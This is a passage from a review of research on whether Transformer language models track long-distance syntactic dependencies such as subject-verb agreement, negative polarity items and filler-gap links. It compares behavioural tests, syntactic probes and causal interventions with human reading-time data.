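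Adding three words took Transformers from near-perfect to below chance, but interference explains this collapse better than distance does. In the long design, the outer link was more than twice as long as the inner one, yet all the English models stayed above chance on it. Lakretz and colleagues conclude that the length of the dependency mattered less than the nesting. The GPT-2 models also did not fall below chance when "cabinet" was singular instead of plural, a change that leaves the number and position of the words the same. Errors did rise somewhat in all conditions of the long design, so the extra words or the extra structure may also have had a smaller effect.

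The finding may not carry over to other Transformers. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) compared surprisal from several Transformers on a related construction and found that they behaved differently.

### Instructions, practice and prompts

Lakretz and colleagues contrasted this result with that of people in an earlier experiment, who made more errors on the inner link than on the outer one but stayed above chance. In *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2024), Andrew Lampinen of Google DeepMind objected to the comparison because the people had received instructions and a good deal of practice before the test, while the models had received neither.

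Lampinen repeated the test on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, adding a short prompt of example sentences before each test item. According to *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026), the prompts contained two or eight examples, and the test covered short and long nested sentences at several levels of embedding. With prompts, Chinchilla outperformed people on almost all structures, including some with deeper nesting than people had faced. Lampinen also reanalysed the human data and found that people may not have performed above chance on the hardest sentences when they first saw them.

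The same study has been cited for opposite arguments. Michaelov and Arnett cite it as evidence that even large models such as Chinchilla often fail on harder grammatical tasks, and suspect that models learn specific patterns instead of a general agreement rule. Both citations are defensible, since the model's success depended on how Lampinen presented the task. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* attributes the success to these models' large context vectors, which give them perfect access to a great deal of information. But the whole test sentence was in the context window with or without the examples, so access alone does not explain why the examples helped. More likely, the examples led the model to expect carefully built sentences in which every noun gets its own verb.

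The two studies show that the failure is not a fixed limit of Transformers, because a Transformer handled the same links after seeing a few examples. They also show that models and people need to be tested under matched conditions before concluding that models do worse. It is unclear how the GPT-2 models would have done with prompts, since Chinchilla is many times larger and both size and prompting changed between the studies. Tests of what a model can do should allow examples, but the unprompted result is still relevant because ordinary text comes without them, and unprompted predictions show what a model does by default.

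### Deeper nesting in recent models

*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tests whether models understand more deeply nested clauses. Its benchmark, CenterBench, has 360 sentences with one to six levels of embedding and 9,720 comprehension questions about who did what. The sentences come in pairs with the same syntax, one describing plausible events ("The mouse that the cat chased hid") and the other implausible ones ("The cat that the mouse chased hid"). A model that relies on general knowledge about cats and mice rather than syntax will get the plausible version right and the implausible one wrong.

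The six models' accuracy fell steadily as the nesting deepened. The decline has more than one cause. In the simplest such sentences, each added clause puts four more words between the outermost subject and its verb, for a total of 24 at six levels. Each clause also adds a competing noun and another dependency to track. Such deep nesting is rare too, and Lakretz and colleagues note that nesting in natural text seldom goes deeper than two levels.

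The comparison within pairs is cleaner because the plausible and implausible versions have the same structure and distances. The gap between them still widened with nesting depth, to a median of more than 25 percentage points. The researchers interpret this as a shift from analysing the sentence to relying on what usually happens. Greater distance could contribute to that shift by making the analysis harder, but so could more nouns or more open links, and the design does not separate these effects.

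### What simple cues can achieve

Guessing from cues is also a problem for agreement tests on ordinary sentences. French past participles agree with an object that comes before the verb. In "Les offres que le directeur a acceptées" ("The offers that the director has accepted"), the participle ends in "-es" because "offres" is feminine plural. The object and the participle are never adjacent, so the construction looks like a good test of long-distance agreement.

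Li, Wisniewski and Crabbé (2021, *Are Transformers a Modern Version of ELIZA?*) extracted 68,497 such sentences from French books. They trained Transformers and LSTMs on French Wikipedia and tested them on choosing between the singular and plural participle. The Transformers scored 93.5% and the LSTMs 80.8%. They also tested four rules that use no grammar. Copying the number of the last noun before the participle gave 88.6%, more than the LSTMs. Copying the number of the first noun gave 69.5%, copying the majority number of the words so far gave 70.0%, and copying the number of the last word that carries one gave 60.3%.

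Li and colleagues then sorted the sentences by how many of the four rules gave the right answer. In "Le nombre d'offres que le directeur a acceptées" ("The number of offers that the director has accepted"), all four rules give the singular, but the correct form is the plural "acceptées".

| Rules that give the right answer | Sentences | LSTMs | Transformers | Transformers, words shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
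| 4 | 32,311 | 96.4% | 99.0% | 88.0% |
| 3 | 13,222 | 84.0% | 95.1% | 73.9% |
| 2 | 8,869 | 66.5% | 89.5% | 54.8% |
| 1 | 10,946 | 55.7% | 84.2% | 37.4% |
| 0 | 3,149 | 34.9% | 74.1% | 32.6% |

The last column gives the Transformers' accuracy after the researchers shuffled the words before the participle, which destroys the syntax but keeps the nouns. On the hardest sentences, shuffling cut accuracy from 74.1% to 32.6%, so the Transformers used word order to find the object, at least much of the time. The misleading cues still caused many errors, since accuracy was 25 points lower on the hardest group than on the easiest. Replacing the content words with random ones of the same grammatical type barely changed accuracy (92.6% overall), so the models did not depend on familiar word combinations.

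The Transformers' accuracy also declined step by step as distance grew, from 95.1% with three or four tokens between object and participle to 83.1% with 13 or 14. Li and colleagues call this a slight decrease. They did not break the figures down by distance and number of helpful rules together, and longer stretches tend to contain more nouns, so some or all of the decline could come from misleading cues rather than distance itself.

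Results at the shortest distance support that suspicion. With only two tokens between the object and the participle, accuracy was 88.0%, lower than at three to eight tokens. In these sentences the subject follows the participle, and the auxiliary verb ("a" or "ont") directly before the participle agrees with the subject, not the object. When the auxiliary's number differed from the object's, the Transformers scored 80% and the LSTMs 41.9%. An attractor next to the participle reduced accuracy more than several additional words did.

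### Agreement in 101 languages

One way to separate the effect of distance from that of attractors is to measure both in a large set of real sentences and estimate their effects together. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) did this with 128,321 minimal pairs from 101 languages. The study located subjects and their verbs or participles in treebanks, which are collections of text with annotated grammar. A program then changed the number, person or gender of one word to make the sentence ungrammatical. A statistical test on the same treebanks screened out cases where the language does not require agreement. In Turkish, for example, a plural subject often takes a singular verb, so changing the verb from plural to singular would leave the sentence correct.

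Jumelet and colleagues tested 42 language models. The best were the base versions of Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. Both averaged 90.2% across all languages, and on English they scored 99.0% and 98.6%, respectively. Scores were higher for larger models and for languages with more text on the web.

The researchers then asked what makes a pair easy or hard. They did not use accuracy for this but the difference in log-probability between the grammatical sentence *s*⁺ and the ungrammatical sentence *s*⁻:

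$$\Delta = \ln P(s^+) - \ln P(s^-)$$

Jumelet and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicts Δ from several factors, separately for the two best models and for Goldfish, a family of small models that each learned a single language. Δ was lower for pairs with mismatching attractors between subject and verb, and higher for pairs with matching ones. The number of words between subject and verb did not lower Δ, which surprised the researchers.

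This is the broadest evidence against a distance effect in agreement, so it matters what the regression can and cannot detect.

Jumelet and colleagues give no figures for the distances between agreeing words. These distances cannot exceed the length of a sentence, and in ordinary text most are short. In Li and colleagues' French sentences, which contain a different and more demanding construction, nearly nine in ten links had six tokens or fewer in between, and only 327 sentences had 13 or 14. Jumelet and colleagues partly corrected for this by keeping at most 100 pairs for each type of agreement in each language and favoring pairs with rare features. Among otherwise similar pairs, the chance of selection rose in proportion to the rarity of the distance. Sampling cannot add distances that the treebanks lack, however, so the result applies only to links within a sentence.

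The regression also controls for other factors, including sentence length, the two kinds of attractor, how the tokenizer splits the two word forms, and the perplexity of the grammatical sentence. Controlling for attractors and sentence length makes sense because the coefficient for distance then describes the effect of extra words in otherwise comparable sentences. Controlling for perplexity could hide part of that effect, because perplexity is averaged over the whole sentence, including the verb. If a model lost track of a distant subject, the correct verb would become more surprising and perplexity would rise, so the regression could attribute the error to perplexity instead of distance. This bias is probably small, since one verb contributes only a small part of a sentence's perplexity. The regression also fits a straight line, mostly to short links, so it could miss a failure that began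 only beyond some distance.

Δ can reveal a weakening that accuracy misses, because the best models are right on nearly every English pair and their accuracy varies little. If a model gives the correct verb a probability of 0.2 and the wrong one 0.002, Δ is about 4.6. If the correct verb's probability drops to 0.02, Δ halves to 2.3, though the model still favors the correct verb. Finding no decline in Δ is therefore a stronger result than finding no decline in accuracy.

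Still, Δ covers the whole sentence. When the subject comes first and the verb stands at position *v*, the words before the verb cancel and two parts remain:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p(w_v^+ \mid w_{<v})}{p(w_v^- \mid w_{<v})} + \sum_{i>v} \ln\frac{p(w_i \mid \ldots w_v^+ \ldots)}{p(w_i \mid \ldots w_v^- \ldots)}$$

The left-hand part measures the model's choice at the verb, where any effect of distance should appear. The right-hand part measures what the later words add, which has nothing to do with finding the subject. Jumelet and colleagues used whole sentences so that one measure would work for languages in which the verb comes before the subject. The average Δ could also stay level while errors rose, if a model became more confident on most long links but failed on a few. A breakdown of accuracy by distance would settle this, but the regression does not provide one.

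Despite these reservations, the result fits what Linzen and colleagues found with a far smaller network. Within a sentence, mismatching nouns make agreement less accurate, while extra words alone have little effect.

### Clauses matter more than words in BERT

Another dependency involves negative polarity items, words such as "ever" and "any" that normally need a negative word in a suitable position. "No guest would ever complain" is grammatical, but "The guest would ever complain" is not. "The guest that no host invited would ever complain" is also ungrammatical, because the "no" is inside the relative clause and cannot license "ever". People often fail to notice the error at first, an effect known as an illusion. The misplaced "no" acts much like an attractor in agreement.

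Earlier experiments with people found that the illusion fades when "ever" moves further from the misplaced "no". Those experiments moved "ever" into another clause, which added both words and clause boundaries. Lee and Vu (2024), in *The effects of distance on NPI illusive effects in BERT*, separated the two. They tested BERT, a Transformer from Google with about 110 million parameters that fills in blanks using text on both sides, and measured its surprisal for "ever" in the blank. They lengthened some sentences with modifiers, which add words but no clause boundaries, and others by the same number of words with an embedded clause such as "said that the author thought".

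| Embedded clauses between "no" and "ever" | Words between them | Surprisal of "ever", correct "no" | Surprisal of "ever", no negation | Pairs in which a misplaced "no" made "ever" less surprising than no negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 1.29 | 10.97 | 91.6% |
| 1 | 13.2 | 5.17 | 11.24 | 72.2% |
| 1 | 17.3 | 4.77 | 10.61 | 72.2% |
| 2 | 17.3 | 8.97 | 10.91 | 44.4% |

The word counts are averages for sentences with a correctly placed "no"; a misplaced "no" was three words closer to "ever". Adding four words without adding a clause barely changed the surprisal of a correct "ever", while adding a clause without adding words raised it by about four. With two clauses between "no" and "ever", a correct "ever" was only slightly less surprising than an "ever" in a sentence without negation, although BERT still ranked the two correctly in every pair. The illusion also weakened as clauses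 were added, but not as words were added.

Lee and Vu used only 36 sentences per condition, all in English, and BERT is an old, small model. Text also probably contains "ever" in the same clause as its "no" far more often than two clauses away, so BERT may have been reacting to an unfamiliar pattern rather than to structural distance. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, but it does show that the number of words between "no" and "ever" does not explain why the link was hard.

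*Do Transformers Show Human-Like Sensitivity to Syntactic Embedding Depth?* (Hao, 2023) supports the same conclusion for agreement. In "the key to the cabinet near the doors", "doors" is closer to the coming verb, but "cabinet" is closer in the syntactic structure because it attaches directly to "key", while "doors" attaches to "cabinet". People make more agreement errors when the structurally closer noun is the one that differs in number from the subject. Hao reports that every version of GPT-2 and GPT-3 tested showed this human pattern, whereas LSTMs show the opposite one. The one-page abstract gives no error rates, so the size of the effect is unclear.

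### Fillers and gaps across clauses

Early LSTM studies of fillers and gaps had reported encouraging results, even across several extra clauses. Da Costa and Chaves (2020), in *Assessing the ability of Transformer-based Neural Models to represent structurally unbounded dependencies*, doubted that these networks had learned the dependency properly and designed a harder test. In "It was the lawyers who I think you said were upset", the verb must agree with "lawyers", so the model must connect the verb to the gap, the gap to "who", and "who" to the noun. They built 320 such sentences from 20 items, with one to four clauses between the noun and the verb.

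The two LSTMs mostly failed, and Transformer-XL, a Transformer with a long attention span, did little better. XLNet also showed little sign of tracking the link. BERT and a mid-sized GPT-2 with 345 million parameters preferred the agreeing verb at all four depths. BERT's preference changed correctly when a pronoun filled the gap, so that the verb no longer depended on "lawyers", but BERT was unreliable in other versions. When the word to predict was a preposition such as "at", BERT's surprisal was correctly highest for a gap without a filler, but unexpectedly low for a filler without a gap. When the word was an adverb at the end of a question, the expected pattern was essentially reversed.

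GPT-2's advantage for the correct verb shrank as the number of intervening clauses grew. Da Costa and Chaves suggest that the model loses the dependency at greater depth. But the number of intervening words also grew, from three to nine, and the added clauses have their own subjects. These include "you", which takes "were", from the second level on, and the plural noun "people" at the fourth. The shrinking margin could therefore reflect distance, depth or interference from these subjects, and most likely reflects a mixture.

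Transformers have since improved on these tests. Desai and Nair note that later work extended the positive LSTM results to Transformers and to islands. Islands are parts of a sentence whose boundaries a filler-gap link may not cross, such as the relative clause in "What did she meet the man who bought?" Results are more mixed for Norwegian and Dutch, where fillers and gaps follow different rules.

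The frequency of a construction seems to matter here as much as distance does. Desai and Nair describe a 2022 study of LSTMs in which performance on each type of filler-gap sentence closely followed how common that type is. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) describes a similar pattern in rarer constructions. One is the parasitic gap, as in "Which report did he file without reading?", where a single filler serves two gaps. Models that learned from small corpora struggled with these constructions unless researchers added enough examples to the training data. The gaps in these sentences are only a few words from the filler. The models lacked training examples of the construction, and Hill's argument predicts the same shortage for long links.

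## Measurements inside the model

Sentence tests show which word a model prefers, but when it prefers the wrong verb form, they do not show where in its computation it failed to link the verb to the subject. To find out, researchers examine the vectors that the model computes to make its prediction. They use probes to try to predict a sentence's syntax from these vectors, and causal interventions to change some of the vectors and see how the output changes.

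### Reading a sentence's syntax off the vectors

A syntactic probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a sentence's grammatical structure from a language model's vectors, without changing the language model. A powerful probe might learn the grammar on its own, so researchers usually give probes few parameters, as *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) explains. If a simple probe does well, they conclude that the vectors already contain the syntax.

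The best-known version is the structural probe, which John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced in 2019. It relies on dependency trees, diagrams that join each word to the word it depends on. In the tree for "The keys to the cabinet vanished", "keys" is one step from "vanished", and "cabinet" connects to "vanished" only through "keys". The probe is a matrix *B* that maps each word's vector *h* into a smaller space. Training adjusts *B* until the squared distance between any two mapped words is close to *t*(*i*, *j*), the number of steps between them in the tree:

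$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2 \approx t(i,j)$$

To recover the tree of a new sentence, a program joins all the words using the set of links with the smallest total length. The probe's accuracy is the share of true links that appear in this set. If the program joins "vanished" to "cabinet" instead of "keys", it has missed the link between subject and verb.

### A logarithmic decline

In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) measured how this accuracy changes with distance, separately for each type of grammatical relation. They trained probes on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and applied them to five Transformers: BERT, two similar models (DeBERTa and ModernBERT), GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J. At each model's best layer, the probes recovered between 76% and 82% of all links.

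In all five models, average accuracy fell steeply over the first few words of distance and then levelled off. The five models use learned, relative and rotary positional encodings, so the decline does not come from one particular scheme. Vigneaux and colleagues then fitted a curve for each relation:

$$\text{accuracy} = a + b \ln \delta$$

Here δ is the distance in words, with adjacent words at distance 1, and *b* is negative if accuracy declines. Each doubling of the distance changes accuracy by the same amount. If *a* is 0.9 and *b* is −0.2, accuracy falls from 76.1% at distance 2 to 62.3% at distance 4, and from 48.4% at distance 8 to 34.5% at distance 16. Both drops are 0.2 × ln 2, or about 13.9 percentage points, but each extra word lowers accuracy by about 7 points between distances 2 and 4 and by less than 2 points between distances 8 and 16. A slope of −0.2 is realistic. When Vigneaux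 and colleagues compared relations with one another, accuracy fell by 0.19 to 0.25, depending on the model, for each unit of average log distance.

Some relations follow the curve closely and others do not:

| Relation | Example of linked words | Distance that covers 90% of links | Fit to the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "not" and "open" in "did not open" | 2 | close |
| Auxiliary | "has" and "opened" in "has opened" | 2 | close |
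| Copula | "is" and "old" in "is very old" | 4 | close |
| Verb modifying a noun | "keys" and "found" in "keys found in the garden" | 10 | poor |
| Coordination | "keys" and "and" in "keys and coins" | 11 | poor |
| Clausal complement | "think" and "needs" in "I think Mara needs them" | 17 | poor |

The relations with a close fit rarely span more than a few words, so their curves are fitted to few distances. Clausal complements have the widest range of distances, and the logarithm fits them poorly because their accuracy hardly declined, not because the results were scattered. The logarithm therefore summarizes the average over short distances fairly well, but there is little reason to extend it to long ones. With the values above, accuracy would reach zero at about 90 words.

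Links were also harder to recover when a relation's head could be any of many dissimilar words. This diversity, the average distance and the spread of distances together accounted for 61% to 75% of the variation among relations, depending on the model.

As a control, Vigneaux and colleagues probed a Transformer that other researchers had trained on sentences with shuffled words. The probe recovered at most 9% of the links, and its accuracy barely changed with distance. They infer that neither the scoring method nor the treebank alone produces the decline. However, accuracy this low could not have fallen much with distance, which weakens the control.

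### Does the probe's accuracy predict behaviour?

Part of the decline may come from the probe rather than the language model. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025), Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues trained probes on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large and tested them on sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", where the adverbs add distance without adding an attractor. A distance of three words reduced accuracy on the subject–verb link by about 40 percentage points. Yet adverbs in the same place had done little harm to GPT-2's choice of verb, and the regression on MultiBLiMP found no loss from extra words. Diego-Simón and colleagues point out that most links in the probe's training data join adjacent words, which biases the probe towards linking neighbours.

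The probe also makes different mistakes from language models. When a phrase such as "by the cat" separated the subject from the verb, the probe often attached the verb to the nearer noun. This happened more often when the two nouns were both singular or both plural, whereas an attractor misleads a language model because its number differs from the subject's.

Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested whether probe accuracy predicts behaviour. They trained three kinds of syntactic probe on each of 32 Transformers with up to 8 billion parameters, then compared the probes' accuracy with the models' accuracy on BLiMP, a collection of 67 sets of 1,000 English minimal pairs. If probes measure the syntax that a model uses, models with better probe scores should also do better on BLiMP.

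The structural probe's scores did not significantly predict overall BLiMP accuracy, explaining only about 5% of its variation. They explained practically none of the variation in accuracy on subject–verb agreement or filler-gap sentences. Among the 13 grammatical phenomena, only the agreement of words like "himself" with their nouns showed a significant relationship. Agarwal and colleagues doubt this result too, because a control probe trained on a task unrelated to syntax also predicted accuracy on one phenomenon, irregular verb forms.

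Comparing models could miss a connection between probe success and model success within a single model, so they also looked at individual sentences. For four difficult test sets, they checked whether the probe recovered the link the model needed, such as the one between subject and verb. In three of these sets, for most models, either the probe or the model succeeded while the other failed in 40% to 60% of the sentences.

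The comparison between models has limited power, since it covers only 32 models, many with similar BLiMP scores. The sentence-level mismatch is harder to dismiss. Agarwal and colleagues did not intervene on the models, so their result does not show whether the models use the syntax that probes recover. But it does mean that the logarithmic curve cannot be converted into an error rate. A drop in probe accuracy from 76% to 62% means that a linear map finds the link less easily, and the model may handle the sentence equally well at both distances.

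### How number information reaches the verb

Li, Wisniewski and Crabbé (2023), in *Assessing the Capacity of Transformer to Abstract Syntactic Representations*, combined a probe with an intervention. They returned to the French participles that agree with a preceding object and added 27,582 sentences in which a relative clause separates a subject from its verb. On average, 11 tokens came between subject and verb, compared with 5 between object and participle. Their Transformers nevertheless chose the right verb form more often (98.9%) than the right participle (94.6%). Li and colleagues suggest this is because nearly every training sentence contains a subject and verb, but only 0.35% contain this participle construction.

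The probe was a simple classifier that predicted from a single token's vector whether the verb or participle was singular or plural. Its accuracy was about 59% on tokens before the noun, which carry no information about the noun's number. Accuracy was 92–93% on tokens between the noun and the verb form, and 74–78% on tokens after the verb form. The noun's number could therefore be read from the tokens in between as well as from the noun.

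Li and colleagues then tested which tokens the prediction depends on. They set the attention weights on certain tokens to zero only at the step where the model predicted the verb form. Earlier steps ran as usual, so other tokens could still carry information from the masked ones.

| Tokens hidden from the prediction | Participle accuracy | Subject–verb accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 98.9% |
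| The noun and its modifiers | 71.4% | 89.1% |
| The relative pronoun "que" | 78.8% | 96.7% |
| Both of these | 66.9% | 86.0% |
| All the other tokens in between | 87.1% | 82.0% |

For subject–verb agreement, hiding the tokens between the subject and the verb reduced accuracy more than hiding the subject did. In the sentences where every simple cue was misleading, hiding the tokens in between reduced accuracy from 94.1% to 51.0%, while hiding the subject reduced it to 67.9%.

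The French results suggest that the last position gets the plural indirectly, rather than straight from "keys". Words such as "to" and "cabinet" also attend to "keys", and their vectors then contain its number, which the last position can take from them. A low attention weight on the subject therefore does not prove that the model has lost the subject's number. The word that supplies the number may also be much closer to the last position than the subject is, which could be one reason why extra words do so little harm to agreement.

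The comparison in the table is not quite even, because the tokens in between usually outnumber the subject and its modifiers, and hiding more tokens disturbs the model more. Li and colleagues also suspect that the model uses these tokens to detect where the relative clause ends, which it must do to choose between the two nouns.

Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, found a similar route with a more selective intervention. They ran a model on pairs of sentences such as "The man near the cabinet" and "The men near the cabinet". Distributed alignment search, the method they used, learns one direction in the vector space, represented by a vector *a* of length 1. It then replaces only the part of the first sentence's vector that lies along this direction with the corresponding part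 from the second sentence:

$$\tilde{h} = h_{\text{first}} + a\,\bigl(a^{\top}(h_{\text{second}} - h_{\text{first}})\bigr)$$

If swapping the activations along one direction changes the prediction from "is" to "are", that direction encodes the noun's number at that point. In early layers, the swap changed the prediction when made at the noun, in middle layers at the words in between, and in later layers at the last word before the verb. The pattern held in four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. A direction learned in one language also worked in others, and worked better between languages with similar grammar. The sentences all followed short templates, so the experiment does not show over what distance models can pass the number along this way.

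### How fillers reach their gaps

Researchers have used the same method to study fillers and gaps. They swap part of a vector from "I know who the man liked" into "I know that the man liked". If that part encodes the filler, a full stop should become more likely and an object such as "him" less likely.

Researchers score the effect by adding the log of the probability ratio of "him" to the full stop before the swap and the log of the inverse ratio after it. A swap with no effect scores 0. If "him" has a probability of 0.2 and the full stop 0.02, and the swap reverses these values, the score is ln 10 + ln 10, or about 4.6.

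*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* applied this test to the Pythia models, a family of openly available Transformers, with seven constructions including questions, relative clauses and sentences like "It was the boy that the man liked". A direction learned from six of the constructions also worked on the seventh, clearly better than on control sentences without a filler. The effect was stronger when the fillers were alike, for instance when both referred to people. So the models seem to use partly the same mechanism for different constructions, though it is sensitive to the words involved.

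Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, found that the effect of a learned direction largely failed to carry over to sentences with new vocabulary and a new template. They therefore relied mainly on activation patching, which needs no training. It copies the whole output of one component, such as a single attention head, from the model's run on one sentence into its run on another.

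Patching gave consistent results on both sets of sentences and supports the idea of a shared mechanism. In a Pythia model with about a billion parameters, the same three attention heads in the middle layers carried information from the filler to the verb in all seven constructions. Kumon and Yanaka found no common set of heads for "any" and "ever", and the path that information took from the licensing word varied with the construction.

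They also checked whether the three heads affect behaviour. Strengthening the heads' output raised accuracy on the BLiMP filler-gap sets, or left it unchanged where it was already near the maximum. It also improved subject–verb agreement across an attractor, so the heads may help link words more generally. Agarwal and colleagues could not find such a connection to behaviour for probes.

These heads bring the filler's information to the verb more directly than the relay does in subject–verb agreement. The French results fit this contrast, because hiding the noun or "que" did more harm than hiding the other tokens in between in the participle construction, which contains a filler and a gap. However, only a few words separate the filler and the verb in Kumon and Yanaka's sentences, so a longer dependency might still need a relay.

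The mechanism appears earlier in training for more common constructions. Pythia reached its final level for embedded questions by step 4,000, but by step 10,000 it had not done so for a construction about 15 times rarer. Desai and Nair intervened on a much smaller model, trained on 100 million words of text chosen to resemble what a child encounters. Its score for questions rose from about 0.8 after a million words to 10.6 after 100 million. Directions learned on questions scored only 6.2 on sentences with a fronted object ("This bicycle, he bought"), and those learned on fronted objects scored 7.8 on questions. The two constructions therefore share only part of the mechanism, although these scores come from the method that Kumon and Yanaka found to overfit.

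One experiment in the 2025 Pythia study lengthened the dependency itself. It took directions learned on one-clause sentences and applied them to two-clause sentences, such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". The swap worked up to "nurse", where the model has no sign yet of a second clause. It lost most of its effect at "said" and recovered gradually towards "liked". The drop may reflect the start of a new clause or an unfamiliar verb, since the one-clause sentences had no verbs of the same class as "said". Distance alone is a poor explanation, because the effect recovered at "liked", the word furthest from the filler.

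## Comparison with human reading times

Human reading times provide a standard for how much harder a longer link should be to process. Interventions can trace a link through a model's layers, but they don't provide that standard. People understand sentences whose subject and verb are far apart, and psychologists have measured how much extra time this takes them. If distance were a special weakness of Transformers, we would expect it to impair a model's predictions at the verb more than it impairs human reading.

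### The dependency locality theory

The psycholinguist Edward Gibson proposed the dependency locality theory in 1998 to explain why some sentences strain a reader's memory. Warren and Gibson (2002) describe two demands that the theory says sentences place on readers. Storage means keeping track of incomplete links, such as a subject whose verb has not yet come. Integration means connecting each new word to the structure built so far, which is harder over longer distances because the memory of the earlier word fades as new words arrive. Gibson (2025), in *Syntax*, still attributes many effects in reading and brain activity to this difficulty.

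Grodner and Gibson (2005), in *Consequences of the Serial Nature of Linguistic Input for Sentenial Complexity*, write the integration cost as a function I(*n*) that grows with the distance *n*, and set I(*n*) = *n* for simplicity. They measure *n* by counting the new people, things and events between the linked words, including the word being read. At the verb in "The nurse supervised", *n* is 1, because the supervising counts as an event. In "The nurse from the clinic supervised" it is 2, because the clinic also counts. In "The nurse who was from the clinic supervised" it is 3, because the tensed verb "was" counts as another event.

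They tested the theory with self-paced reading, in which the reader presses a key to reveal each word and the time between presses is recorded. Forty-nine people read sentences like these, some with a further layer of embedding, so that the predicted difficulty at "supervised" ranged from 1 to 7. The predictions accounted for 89% of the variation in average reading time at that verb. The fit is close, but it is based on only six averages, and the difference in reading time between sentences with no modifier and those with "from the clinic" was not statistically reliable by itself.

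Memory and prediction have opposite effects at the verb. Readers who rely on expectations should slow down where a rare construction begins and find the verb easier the longer they have been expecting it. Grodner and Gibson's other experiment used clauses such as "The reporter who the photographer sent to the editor". Readers spent 422 ms on "sent", compared with 355 ms when the reporter was the sender. They did not slow down at "the photographer", where the unusual word order begins.

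### From surprisal to reading time

Surprisal theory, which John Hale and Roger Levy developed in the 2000s, holds that the time a reader needs for a word rises in proportion to its surprisal, a measure of how unpredictable the word is in context. Language models can estimate surprisal. To test a model, researchers first fit a regression that predicts reading times from simple properties such as word length and frequency. They then add the model's surprisal estimates and measure how much the fit improves.

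*The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) summarises evidence that surprisal predicts reading times in eleven languages, and that reading time rises linearly with surprisal across more than 2.2 million English data points. Within a family of models, however, the larger ones predict human reading times less accurately.

A good fit to reading times across a whole text is weak evidence of how a model handles distance, because word length and frequency account for much of the variation. A test of distance has to compare reading times at the verb in sentences that differ only in the length of the dependency.

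### A controlled test with 475 readers

Nusbaumer, de-Dios-Flores and colleagues (2026) built such a test in *STRUCTURALCOST*. They collected 40,800 observations, each of one person reading one sentence, from 475 native English speakers. The main part has 60 sets of six sentences. The sentences in each set have the same subject and main verb, and differ only in the words between the two. The table uses the violinist set as an example, but its times are averages over all sets. The third column applies Grodner and Gibson's counting method.

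| Words between "The violinist" and "leaves" | Number of words | Integration cost at "leaves" | Mean time at the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 | 490 ms |
| "in the large orchestra" | 4 | 2 | 512 ms |
| "that followed the conductor" | 4 | 3 | 539 ms |
| "that the conductor followed" | 4 | 3 | 583 ms |
| "that followed the conductor that worked in the orchestra" | 9 | 5 | 504 ms |
| "that the conductor that the whole orchestra admired followed" | 9 | 5 | 553 ms |

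With a four-word gap, the delay compared with no gap ranged from 22 ms when the gap was a phrase to 93 ms when it was a clause in which the violinist is the one followed. The 22 ms delay is below 35 ms, which Nusbaumer and colleagues set as the smallest difference worth counting. Added clauses affected reading times more than added words did, as with BERT's predictions of "ever".

Some of the delay after "that the conductor followed" may not come from linking "leaves" to its subject, "the violinist". In self-paced reading, difficulty with one word often slows reading of the next, and the hard verb "followed" comes directly before "leaves". Grodner and Gibson put a phrase between the two verbs to prevent this, and their main verb took about the same time to read after both kinds of clause (401 and 404 ms).

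A regression over the verb times estimated that each extra word between subject and verb added about 3 ms, but the increase was not steady. Averaged over sentence types, readers spent 490 ms on the verb with no gap, about 545 ms after four words and 528 ms after nine. They were faster after two clauses than after one, for both kinds of clause, which contradicts the locality theory. Nusbaumer and colleagues suggest that readers adapt after handling the same structure once in the sentence, but they leave the question open.

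Two features of the design could also have contributed. No comprehension questions followed the doubly embedded sentences, so some readers may have stopped working out who did what. Grodner and Gibson discarded trials with wrong answers for this reason, and their readers answered only about 77% of questions on embedded sentences correctly. The verb is also the third word of the shortest sentence type and the twelfth of the longest. Reading studies often control for a word's position in the sentence, but this regression did not. If people speed up as a sentence goes on, that would hide part of the slowdown caused by distance.

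### What the models predicted

Nusbaumer and colleagues computed surprisal for the same sentences with three sizes each of GPT-2, Pythia and Mamba. Mamba is a state-space model rather than a Transformer, and carries a compressed memory forward from word to word. They also included n-gram models, which estimate a word's probability from counts of short word sequences, here limited to five tokens.

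Over all words, surprisal from every model, including the n-gram models, which cannot represent long dependencies, correlated with reading times at 0.51 to 0.53. The models differed only at the main verb. When four words separated the verb from its subject, the correlation was 0.31 to 0.39 for the neural models and about 0.15 for the n-gram models, too low to distinguish from zero. Across the three four-word constructions, the neural models' surprisal at the verb also followed the same order as human reading times. It was lowest after the phrase, higher after "that followed the conductor" and highest after "that the conductor followed". At nine words, the difference between the two kinds of clause shrank.

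Larger models did no better. At nine words, the correlation was 0.35 for the smallest Pythia (70 million parameters) and 0.26 for the largest (12 billion), but the margins of error overlap too widely to establish that larger models do worse. The smallest Mamba had the highest correlation, 0.41, which Nusbaumer and colleagues tentatively link to its limited memory. However, the two larger Mambas have the same kind of memory and reached only 0.27 and 0.29.

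Ranking constructions correctly is easier than predicting how long people take to read them. Nusbaumer and colleagues tested whether models can predict these times. They used a separate collection of stories to estimate how many milliseconds each bit of surprisal slows a reader, then converted the models' surprisal into predicted delays at the verb.

| Words between subject and verb | Extra time people took | Predicted from Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | Predicted from Pythia, 70 million parameters |
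|---|---|---|---|
| "in the large orchestra" | 22 ms | −0.07 ms | −1.84 ms |
| "that followed the conductor" | 49 ms | −1.25 ms | −2.13 ms |
| "that the conductor followed" | 93 ms | 0.03 ms | −1.42 ms |
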